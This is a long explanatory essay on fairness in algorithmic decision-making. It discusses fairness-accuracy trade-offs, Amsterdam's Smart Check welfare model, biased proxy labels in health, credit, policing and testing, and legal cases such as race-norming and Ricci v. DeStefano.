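Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward data to estimate how much public safety a court would give up for parity. Using records for 3,377 Black and white defendants, they trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race as an input. Every rule they compared detained 30 per cent of defendants. A single cut-off for all defendants prevented more violent crime than any other rule, but it detained 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones. Each fairness rule needed different cut-offs by race or, in the last row below, by race and number of convictions.

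| Rule | Share of detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with a similar number of convictions | 10% | 4% |

These harms are substantial, and some fall on other defendants. Under equal detention rates, about one detainee in six is in jail in place of someone riskier.

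Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied four programmes with too little money to reach everyone:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, had to decide which apartment buildings to inspect first.
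- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 pupils in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- An imagined programme would help 1,000 American school projects that might not reach their crowdfunding targets.

All the models began with large gaps in true-positive rates between groups. In Johnson County, the models the researchers would have chosen on accuracy alone were 40 to 100 per cent more likely to identify a white person who needed help than a Black person who did. The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise the true-positive rates. They chose the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on the next period's, as a real agency would have to. The gaps shrank greatly, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

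The two-group example helps to explain how both findings can be right. A parity rule reduces the expected number of successes by the number of places it reassigns, multiplied by the difference in the chance of success between the people who lose those places and the people who gain them. For demographic parity with 700 places, the reduction was 45 successes. With 400 places, the employer can take 200 high scorers from each group without losing any successes.

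Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that scarcity had a similar effect in their programmes. When an agency can help only a few people, many others just below the cut-off are also in real need, so swapping some of them in reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect a larger loss of accuracy where an agency can help more people, or where the model predicts much less accurately for one group. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the Broward result reasonably well, since a court that detains 30 per cent of defendants is detaining many people besides the riskiest few.

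The two studies also equalised different measures. Rodolfa and colleagues never required equal selection rates, which moved more places than equal true-positive rates did in the two-group example. They reported precision, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted crimes by people the court released, a measure that can make the same change look larger. Under demographic parity, precision across the 700 places falls from 80 per cent to 74, while the number of people who would have succeeded but got no place rises by 10 per cent, from 440 to 485.

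Some recent work tries to reduce the loss by accepting small gaps. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which covers eight kinds of decision, treats a gap in selection rates of less than ten percentage points as broadly acceptable, as a research convention and not a legal standard. In the 700-place example, narrowing the gap to ten points means taking 400 people from A and 300 from B, which loses 30 successes instead of 45. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the whole range of such compromises and looks for decision rules that no other rule beats on both fairness and results. Between the single cut-off and demographic parity, moving ten places from A to B always loses three successes, so the calculation alone gives no reason to stop at one point rather than another.

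*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) goes further and argues that the impossibility results often exaggerate the practical problem. It cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting the conflicting measures once the researchers allowed small gaps. A system that selects few people can have small gaps in every rate, so these findings can be consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues about approximate fairness, despite the apparent conflict. Suppose the employer in the two-group example has only 200 places and takes 118 high scorers from A and 82 from B. Precision is 80 per cent and the true-positive rate is 16 per cent in both groups, while the false-positive rate is 6 per cent in A and 3 per cent in B. An auditor who tolerates five-point gaps would pass the system on all three measures, although A's false-positive rate is still twice B's. Whether that ratio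 matters depends on what happens to the people affected.

All these results treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) lets people change their behaviour in response to the rule, and proves that a suitable rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal precision, even when the groups face different costs. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect system can do this only if the base rates end up equal. This might work in areas such as tax compliance, where people may respond to the chance of an audit. It is less promising for applicants held back by bad schools, who cannot change their records when an employer changes its cut-off.

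### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair scoring system. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city began designing its system, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. By the city's figures, they found nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

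Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the model with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Their account, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), describes the model's 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on records of 3,400 past investigations, which could have reflected any prejudice among caseworkers.

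The city also had to choose a fairness measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much this choice mattered.

| Measure for the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
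| Of those who did not need investigating, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, share flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

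To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among those who had not, it did the reverse. The retrained model still applied one formula to everyone, and on the test data the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Whether a builder may lawfully use nationality or race this way is a separate question.

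Other gaps grew. The share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the disadvantage grew for parents, who already faced more wrongful flags than other people. The proofs show that certain measures cannot all be equal, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, as perfect prediction would in the two-group example. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorem when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. Amsterdam had changed the weights without giving the model better information.

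Some of the people Smart Check would have scored opposed it throughout. The city's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded officials to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 it asked them to stop the project altogether. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that migrant women could be treated unfairly even if the figures for migrants as a whole were equal.

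The city went ahead with a live pilot in the summer of 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

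Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the city had probably set the cut-off too low. That would explain the extra flags but not who received them. With so few applications in each group, chance may have contributed too. Rodolfa and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in Kansas, where their corrections worked consistently for Black residents but much less consistently for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11 per cent of the data. In both places, a correction that looked good on past data was less reliable for the next set of people.

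The impossibility results explain why the measures conflicted after the reweighting, but Smart Check also failed on the one measure the city had chosen, and it was not accurate enough to justify the risk. Project staff wanted perhaps another year to improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than staff do on almost every sensitive characteristic.

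Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, although it felt "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

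## Whether the recorded data measure merit and need

Amsterdam evaluated its model against its caseworkers' past findings. If the caseworkers had searched some people's finances more thoroughly than others', the city's figures for wrongful flags were unreliable too. The same doubt applies to most scoring systems. In the two-group example, "success" means recorded success, so two people with the same moral views can disagree about the 50 and 20 per cent selection rates because only one of them trusts the records.

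### Two assumptions about the records

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes three spaces that developers often treat as one. The construct space contains the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as a college applicant's determination. The observed space contains the measurements that stand in for those qualities, such as a survey in which applicants rate their own determination. The decision space contains the results, such as a college place. Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone designing a fair system has to assume something about it.

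The assumption "what you see is what you get" is that measurements closely reflect the qualities they are meant to measure. A college that accepts it believes some combination of test scores and school grades ranks applicants correctly by ability. The assumption "we're all equal" is that groups are nearly alike in the qualities that matter, so a large gap in the measurements must come from how the qualities are measured. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for Black pupils.

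Each assumption supports a different rule. If the records are accurate, a fair system treats people with similar records similarly, which in the two-group example means roughly a single cut-off. If the groups are alike even though their records differ, a fair system gives them similar results, which means demographic parity. But parity turns away stronger applicants for weaker ones if the records are accurate, and a single cut-off carries over any distortion in them. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, links the first assumption to equal treatment and the second to equal outcomes.

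Someone can trust the records and still reject the single cut-off. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, object to any system whose gap in results is larger than the true gap between the groups. In the two-group example with 700 places, the single cut-off produces a gap of 30 percentage points in selection rates, although the base rates differ by only 18 points. It therefore fails their test even if every record is accurate. They conclude that people who trust the records should want equalised odds. A defender of the single cut-off can reply that everyone selected had a better chance of success than anyone rejected.

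Yeom and Tschantz also doubt that either assumption is often exactly true, and allow for records that are partly distorted. If half of the 18-point difference in base rates were distortion, the true difference would be nine points. Keeping the gap in selection rates to nine points would mean selecting 395 people from A and 305 from B.

Nobody can find the right figure by studying the records more closely. Suppose an employer once hired all 2,000 people and supervisors judged who succeeded. Perhaps 590 people in A and 410 in B did the job well, and the supervisors recorded this correctly. Or perhaps 590 people in each group did it well, and the supervisors marked 180 good workers from B as failures. The records would be the same in both cases, and so would the score a developer would train on them and every fairness metric in the previous section.

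Some people hold "we're all equal" as a moral principle instead. They accept that the groups now differ in achievement, but think a decision should ignore differences caused by things people could not control, such as the quality of a neighbourhood school. Evidence that the records are accurate doesn't refute this view, which is close to Roemer's and leads to the same mathematics.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

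The best-known evidence of distortion comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software did not use race. It automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

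The researchers compared each patient's score with the illnesses and costs that followed. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

The developer had trained the software to predict medical costs, not illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by them. The score predicted cost accurately for both races, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost would have passed the software. In the top 5 per cent by predicted risk, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white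 patients $34,059.

An auditor who checked selection rates would have passed it too, or even thought it favoured Black patients. Black patients made up 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold. Demographic parity would have given them fewer places, although they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for white patients. The records were distorted and the groups differed in their actual health, so neither of the two assumptions held.

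Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The result overstates what a model could be expected to achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a developer has to predict. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

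| What the model predicts | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it ranked highest. Those patients accounted for more of the total illness and less of the total cost. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost then reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

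Optum, which makes the software, called the researchers' conclusions misleading, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It said hospitals should combine the score with other information, above all a doctor's knowledge of the patient. But the doctors in the study corrected very little of the score's bias. Black patients were 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, and would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

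Supporters of equal treatment have no reason to resist this remedy, since the new model ignores race just as the old one did.

### Thin credit files

Credit records pose a different problem, because they can be less informative about one group even when they are right about it on average. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. A common credit score was 7 to 9 per cent worse at separating future defaulters from other borrowers among minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Many of them had thin files, with few past loans or a short history. A careful borrower with a thin file may get the same middling score as a careless one, and a lender who can't tell them apart may refuse both, which keeps the careful borrower's file thin.

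Training a separate model for each group or using more advanced software barely reduced the difference in accuracy. Blattner and Nelson therefore attribute the difference more to the data in credit files than to the scoring formula. In their model of the mortgage market, making the score equally precise for everyone cut the gaps in approval rates by about half, even though the groups' default risks still differed. Lenders would need new information to achieve equal precision, such as records of other regular payments. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about software. Their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a standard score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and improved these borrowers' credit standing, because it worked better with poor data.

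A more recent study, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47 per cent of white borrowers. These figures make it hard to argue that credit scores simply understate how well Black borrowers repay. If anything, the score overstated their chances of repaying. Blattner and Nelson did not find this pattern among mortgage applicants, a narrower group.

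Both findings can be true, because a score can be too generous to a group on average and still fail to identify the many members who would repay. Bakker and colleagues also found that Black people received lower scores than white people who later had the same repayment record.

They traced much of the difference in repayment to childhood. They compared children who moved at different ages and estimated that growing up in a particular place explains at least half of the repayment gaps between hometowns. Income and wealth together explain at most about a third of the gaps by race, family income or hometown. These results suggest to a lender that the gap in repayment is mostly real. They also strengthen the case for disregarding the gap for someone who holds "we're all equal" as a moral principle, since nobody chooses their hometown.

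### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their software usually predicts who will be arrested. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences. Two people who are equally likely to reoffend may therefore have different chances of arrest, and software trained on arrests will give them different scores.

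Many researchers try to avoid this by counting only arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Fogliato and colleagues tested that approach on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of incidents with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender. Most of the difference came from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89 per cent of the recorded offenders were Black, and in 54 per cent of simple assaults in Nashville, where 57 per cent were Black. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar.

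Arrest records may therefore exaggerate Black offending for drugs and understate it for assault. The study omits unreported crimes and cannot identify wrongful arrests. Even so, a court that assumes arrests always exaggerate Black defendants' risk could correct its software in the wrong direction.

### Tests that predict grades and job performance

Psychologists have studied a similar question about employment and admissions tests since the 1960s, under the name differential prediction. They fit one formula that predicts everyone's later performance from their test scores, then check whether members of a group do better or worse than it predicts. If a test understated the ability of Black applicants, those who were hired or admitted should do better than predicted.

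Most studies have found the opposite. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) traces the research from Cleary's 1968 study of three colleges to Mattern and Patterson's analysis of over 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. In that analysis, a formula shared across racial groups consistently predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* (Berry and Zhao, 2015) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive tests and African Americans' job performance.

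The evidence on Hispanic applicants is less settled. In 2020, Berry and colleagues concluded that cognitive tests often understate their job performance. *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias* (2021) found that the tests overstate it by 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations. The disagreement depends partly on how researchers adjust for missing data, since employers measure performance only among people they have hired.

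Aguinis has long criticised the standard statistical method. In a 2010 simulation of nearly 16 billion samples, Aguinis and colleagues found that it tends to miss cases where a test score means more for one group than for another, and to indicate that a test favours minority applicants when it may not. Aguinis and Culpepper later compared formulas on the college data. The formula that let both the starting level and the effect of the score vary by race fitted best in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students. This is good evidence against using a single formula, but it does not show which group a single formula underestimates.

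An imperfect test can also produce overprediction by itself. Suppose that performance rises by half a point for every point of true ability, that B's average ability is one point below A's, and that ability accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in scores within each group. The rest is luck. A high score in B is then more likely to owe something to luck, because high ability is rarer there. Among people with the same score, members of B will perform worse on average by

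0.5 × (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.1 points

The common formula overpredicts B's performance, although ability affects performance equally in both groups. The calculation assumes a real difference in average ability. If the groups had the same average ability and the test understated B's, B's members would perform better than predicted. Most studies of Black students and workers have not found this.

All of this depends on how performance is measured. A student's grades also reflect the difficulty of the courses and the quality of the college's advice, and a worker's rating reflects a supervisor's opinion. If a formula appears to overpredict B's performance by 0.2 standard deviations, but supervisors rate B 0.3 below B's actual performance, the formula underpredicts actual performance by 0.1.

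*Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* largely avoided this problem by using objective measures of performance for 972 workers at a clothing manufacturer. It found that a common cut-off on an aptitude test understated how well Black applicants would perform. Results from one firm can't overturn decades of research, but they give employers good reason to check what their own ratings measure.

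### Checks on a particular system

The evidence differs so much between hospitals, lenders, courts and employers that neither assumption is safe as a default. A developer can test the records in a particular system, and the easiest first step is usually to compare them with a second measure of the outcome that does not depend on the people or institutions that produced the first. The hospital study used blood tests, which do not depend on how much an insurer spent. An employer could compare supervisors' ratings with sales or error counts. If the second measure also shows the gap between groups, the original records become more credible, though both measures could share a fault.

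An audit of labels examines the target, which is what the developer told the system to predict. The auditor asks how the target differs from the purpose of the decision, then retrains the model on other reasonable targets and compares who ranks highest. The hospital study did this with the same kinds of inputs and the same training method. An employer could also have assessors regrade a sample of past work without knowing who did it.

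Neither check shows how rejected applicants would have performed. Blattner and Nelson found two partial substitutes for this missing information. They tracked how people who had been refused a mortgage repaid other debts, such as car loans, since borrowers who default on those often default on mortgages too. They also used the fact that banks lend more freely just before government examinations of how well they serve their local communities. The extra borrowers show how people near the approval cut-off repay.

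A trial is a more direct way to answer the question. In the two-group example, the employer could give 650 of the 700 places to high scorers and fill the other 50 by lottery from the middle band. The lottery treats A and B alike and would admit about 25 people from each. If the score is accurate, the trial would produce on average 15 fewer successes than giving all 700 places to high scorers.

Suppose that B's middle-band applicants really succeed 65 per cent of the time and A's 50 per cent. After one round, the expected difference would be about four people, which could easily be luck. After eight rounds, with about 200 people from each group, it would be 30, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. The employer would then have good evidence that the score underrates B's applicants.

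The trial's result still depends on who records success. If supervisors underrate B's workers, they may underrate the lottery winners too, and the employer could wrongly conclude that the score was sound. An employer who suspects this should judge the trial by a measure the supervisors do not control, such as each worker's output.

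## Whether a system may use group membership to correct its results

An employer who learns from a trial that its score underrates group B will want to correct it, and most corrections require somebody to know which applicants belong to B. Supporters of equal treatment object to deciding people's cases by group, but a developer can avoid that by, for instance, using group membership only to check the results afterwards.

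The 1,000-place version of the two-group example is useful for comparing the methods because none of them needs to reduce the expected number of successes. Once the 700 high scorers have places, the expected total is 710 successes whichever 300 of the 600 middle-band applicants the employer picks.

Suppose also that a river divides the applicants' city. In every score band, 90 per cent of B's applicants live north of it and 90 per cent of A's live south. Within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to succeed.

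### Deleting the protected input

The simplest measure is to leave group membership out of the model's inputs. Two applicants whose records differ only in group then get the same score, which is what supporters of equal treatment want. Supporters of equal outcomes expect this to achieve little, because the remaining inputs usually include proxies for group membership.

The river example shows why. Overall, 59 per cent of A and 41 per cent of B would succeed. A model trained on addresses alone predicts a success rate of 42.8 per cent for northerners (0.9 × 41 + 0.1 × 59) and 57.2 per cent for southerners. That difference of 14.4 points is four-fifths of the 18-point difference between the groups, although the address predicts success only because it indicates the group. The model gives a northerner from A a lower score because most of their neighbours are from B, and a southerner from B a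 higher one because most of theirs are from A.

Real records contain many such inputs. Banks and colleagues find it hard to think of any area of American life without racial associations, and they expect the problem to grow as developers train models on images, audio and video. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a model that Amazon built to review CVs. Sex was not an input, but Amazon had hired very few engineers from women's colleges, and the model marked down applications that mentioned one.

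Deleting group membership can also make a model less accurate. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, imagine a company hiring software engineers. Among majority applicants, those who took more optional computer science courses do better on the job. Minority applicants took fewer, partly because they felt unwelcome, and the number of courses barely predicts their performance. A model that ignores group membership gives the courses the same weight for everyone and rejects many good minority engineers. A model that includes it can give the courses less weight for minority applicants, which makes it more accurate and narrows the gap between the groups. The data are invented, but the example suggests that a single formula does not always treat like cases alike.

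Ferrara would judge equal treatment by a model's behaviour instead of its list of inputs. The Equal Treatment Inspector would fail a model that relied on which side of the river people live on, since their address reveals their group. The test therefore catches proxies that remain after group membership is deleted from the inputs, but it can also fail a model for using relevant experience if one group has more of it.

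A narrower method in the same thesis tests whether group membership still predicts a person's rank among people with the same task-relevant qualifications. A ranking that used experience could pass, but it would fail if it also favoured southerners. The method cannot settle a dispute about which qualifications are relevant, because the auditor has to decide that.

### Testing results by group

Using group data to test a system does not change anyone's result. With a lottery for the middle band, an audit of the 1,000 places would find selection rates of 65 and 35 per cent, and the same people would still have the places. Most people on both sides accept this use of group data.

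*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, surveyed 75 American bills on AI from January 2022 to September 2024. About 82 per cent of those concerned with discrimination regulated a system's results, usually by requiring tests or audits. Bans on particular inputs were much less common.

However, an audit can make it harder for a company to defend its system. Amazon discovered the fault in its CV model in 2015, before using it. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out that if Amazon had used the model anyway, it would have struggled to claim that it had no alternative, because it could have fixed the model.

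### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that no single correct model exists before a developer considers fairness. The developer must choose a target, a set of records, the inputs and a training method, and some steps involve random draws. Models built in different ways may be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals. Kim cites experiments by Black and Fredrikson in which removing one person from the training data surprisingly often changed the result for somebody else.

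Equally accurate models can also differ greatly in the gaps they produce between groups. In the 1,000-place example, B can get anywhere from 200 to 500 places with no change in the expected number of successes.

A developer looking for a less discriminatory alternative trains many versions and records the accuracy and the gap between groups for each. The developer then discards any version if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining versions form what Ho and Xiang call the Pareto frontier, where a smaller gap always means lower accuracy. Testing the chosen version on fresh data is wise, because the best of a thousand versions probably scored well partly by luck.

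It also matters why the gap shrinks. Kim mentions a screening model that favoured applicants named Jared who had played lacrosse at school. Dropping those inputs removes an advantage unrelated to the job, and few supporters of equal treatment would object. But a search might also find a rule that gives the middle-band places to northerners. That rule selects 270 people from B and 30 from A, for totals of 470 and 530, and does not use group membership. It narrows the gap only because address is a proxy for group, so a supporter of equal treatment could fairly call it a disguised group preference. A program that compares only accuracy and gaps would count both changes as improvements.

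Test designers tried a similar search long before machine learning. In 1976 five Black candidates failed the Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents, and the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued on their behalf. Under the settlement, the exam's designers had to prefer questions that Black and white candidates answered correctly at similar rates. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, part of a 1989 report on employment tests, says this reduced the gap in scores only modestly. The questions with the smallest gaps were mostly very easy or very hard, and another rule in the settlement excluded the hard ones. Choosing questions for their small gaps also tends to make a test less reliable for average and strong candidates. Such a search is still worth making, but it may find little.

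### Reweighting the training data

Amsterdam reweighted its training records by nationality, but the finished model did not use nationality to score anyone. Researchers use the term "disparate learning processes" for methods like this, which use group membership during training but not to make predictions.

Reweighting still affects individuals through the remaining proxies. A developer who gives more weight to past successes in B will raise the predicted success of anyone who resembles B's applicants, including northerners. If the effect were just strong enough to break ties, the middle-band places would again go to 270 northerners from B and 30 from A. The 30 southerners in B's middle band would get no places, though each would have had an even chance in a lottery. Critics cited by Kim object that these methods can harm some members of the group they are meant to help.

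| Measure, with 1,000 places | Taken from A | Taken from B | When somebody uses group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the input and hold a lottery | 650 | 350 | Never |
| Test the results by group | 650 | 350 | After the decisions |
| Choose or train a model that favours northerners | 530 | 470 | While building the model |
| Set a lower cut-off for B | 500 | 500 | For each applicant |

Supporters of equal outcomes will generally accept reweighting if it works. Supporters of equal treatment are more likely to accept it when it is used to correct faulty records, such as a dataset with too few people from B, than when it is used to reach a chosen ratio.

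### Within-group scoring at the US Employment Service

A lower cut-off for B is the only measure in the table that gives two people with identical records different results because of their group. The American government did much the same with an aptitude test in the 1980s.

The US Employment Service helped state job offices decide which applicants to send to employers. By 1980, its research indicated that its General Aptitude Test Battery helped predict performance in nearly every job. But on average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants scored about half a standard deviation below them. Gottfredson writes in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that the Service feared employers would avoid the test because of these gaps.

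It therefore converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other"). A raw score of 300 for one family of skilled jobs became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. Offices referred people in order of percentile, which gave each group about the same referral rate. The offices didn't tell applicants about the conversion, and few employers understood it.

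The Justice Department threatened to sue the Service for discriminating against white applicants. In 1986 the two agencies agreed to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had studied it. The committee illustrated two ideas of fairness with a study of 136 carpenters whose supervisors had rated their work.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
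| Of those who passed the test, share who did the job poorly | 13% | 38% |
| Of those who did the job well, share who failed the test | 15% | 50% |

The top row suggests that the test overrated Black carpenters, and the bottom row that it excluded too many good ones. The same conflict later divided ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS. The committee gave more weight to the bottom row because it thought the errors of an imperfect test should not fall mainly on groups that already suffered from discrimination.

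It also found that adjusting scores only slightly reduced how well they predicted job performance. On raw scores, an office that referred the top 20 per cent of majority applicants would refer only about 4 per cent of minority applicants. Within-group scoring raised this to 20 per cent and lowered the correlation between test score and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. Under less favourable assumptions, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.18, which could matter to an employer with 10 or 20 candidates for each job. The reduction was small mainly because even the raw scores predicted performance weakly.

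The committee also described an adjustment that shrinks as a test predicts performance better. If r is the correlation between score and performance and m is the gap between the groups' average scores, the office adds (1 − r²) × m to each minority score. This closes 91 per cent of the gap when r is 0.3, and the adjustment falls to zero when the test predicts performance perfectly.

In 1989 the committee recommended that the Service continue adjusting scores. It also suggested referring everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted ranking, so that no one would lose a referral. An employer who asked for four candidates might then meet six. This would postpone the conflict, since the employer would still have the same number of jobs.

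Gottfredson accused the committee of presenting a political preference as science. An imperfect test rejects low scorers of every race who could do the job, but the adjustment raised the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. The higher scorers among them gained most, because offices worked down from the top of the list. Gottfredson also recalculated the carpenters' results, adjusting scores until good Black and white workers failed at about the same rate. Thirty-one Black carpenters would then pass instead of 13, but 17 of the 31 would be poor at the job. These objections are serious, but they don't explain why a good Black carpenter should accept a 50 per cent chance of rejection.

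Congress sided with the critics in 1991 and banned adjusted scores and separate cut-offs. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results of" employment tests on the basis of race, sex or the other traits in Title VII. The ban may leave some gaps. The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) thought Congress had probably not meant to stop "expanded certification", under which the state added names from under-represented groups to a hiring manager's list. Kim notes that a model trained on CVs might not count as an employment test.

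The ban does not apply outside employment. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta because its software disproportionately showed adverts for housing in mostly Black areas to Black users and adverts for housing in mostly white areas to white users. Meta agreed to add a second system that rebalances the audience for each advert.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city's decision to discard exam results because they were unequal. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design them. The firm interviewed and observed officers at work, and included extra minority firefighters in its research so that the exams would not favour white candidates. Two of the three assessors on every oral panel were from minorities.

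| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 | 6 of 19 | 3 of 15 |
| Captain | 16 of 25 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

On the lieutenant exam, the Black pass rate was 54 per cent of the white rate, which is also the ratio of B's selection rate to A's under the lottery for 1,000 places. The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers, so the exams made 19 people eligible for immediate promotion, 17 of them white and two Hispanic.

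Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, told the city's Civil Service Board that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and spent more than $1,000, partly to pay a neighbour to read the books onto tape. The city threw out the results. Ricci and other white and Hispanic firefighters sued, lost in two lower courts, and won 5–4 in the Supreme Court.

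Justice Kennedy's majority opinion held that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, which is disparate treatment whatever the motive. An employer may do this to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable. Besides the gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap.

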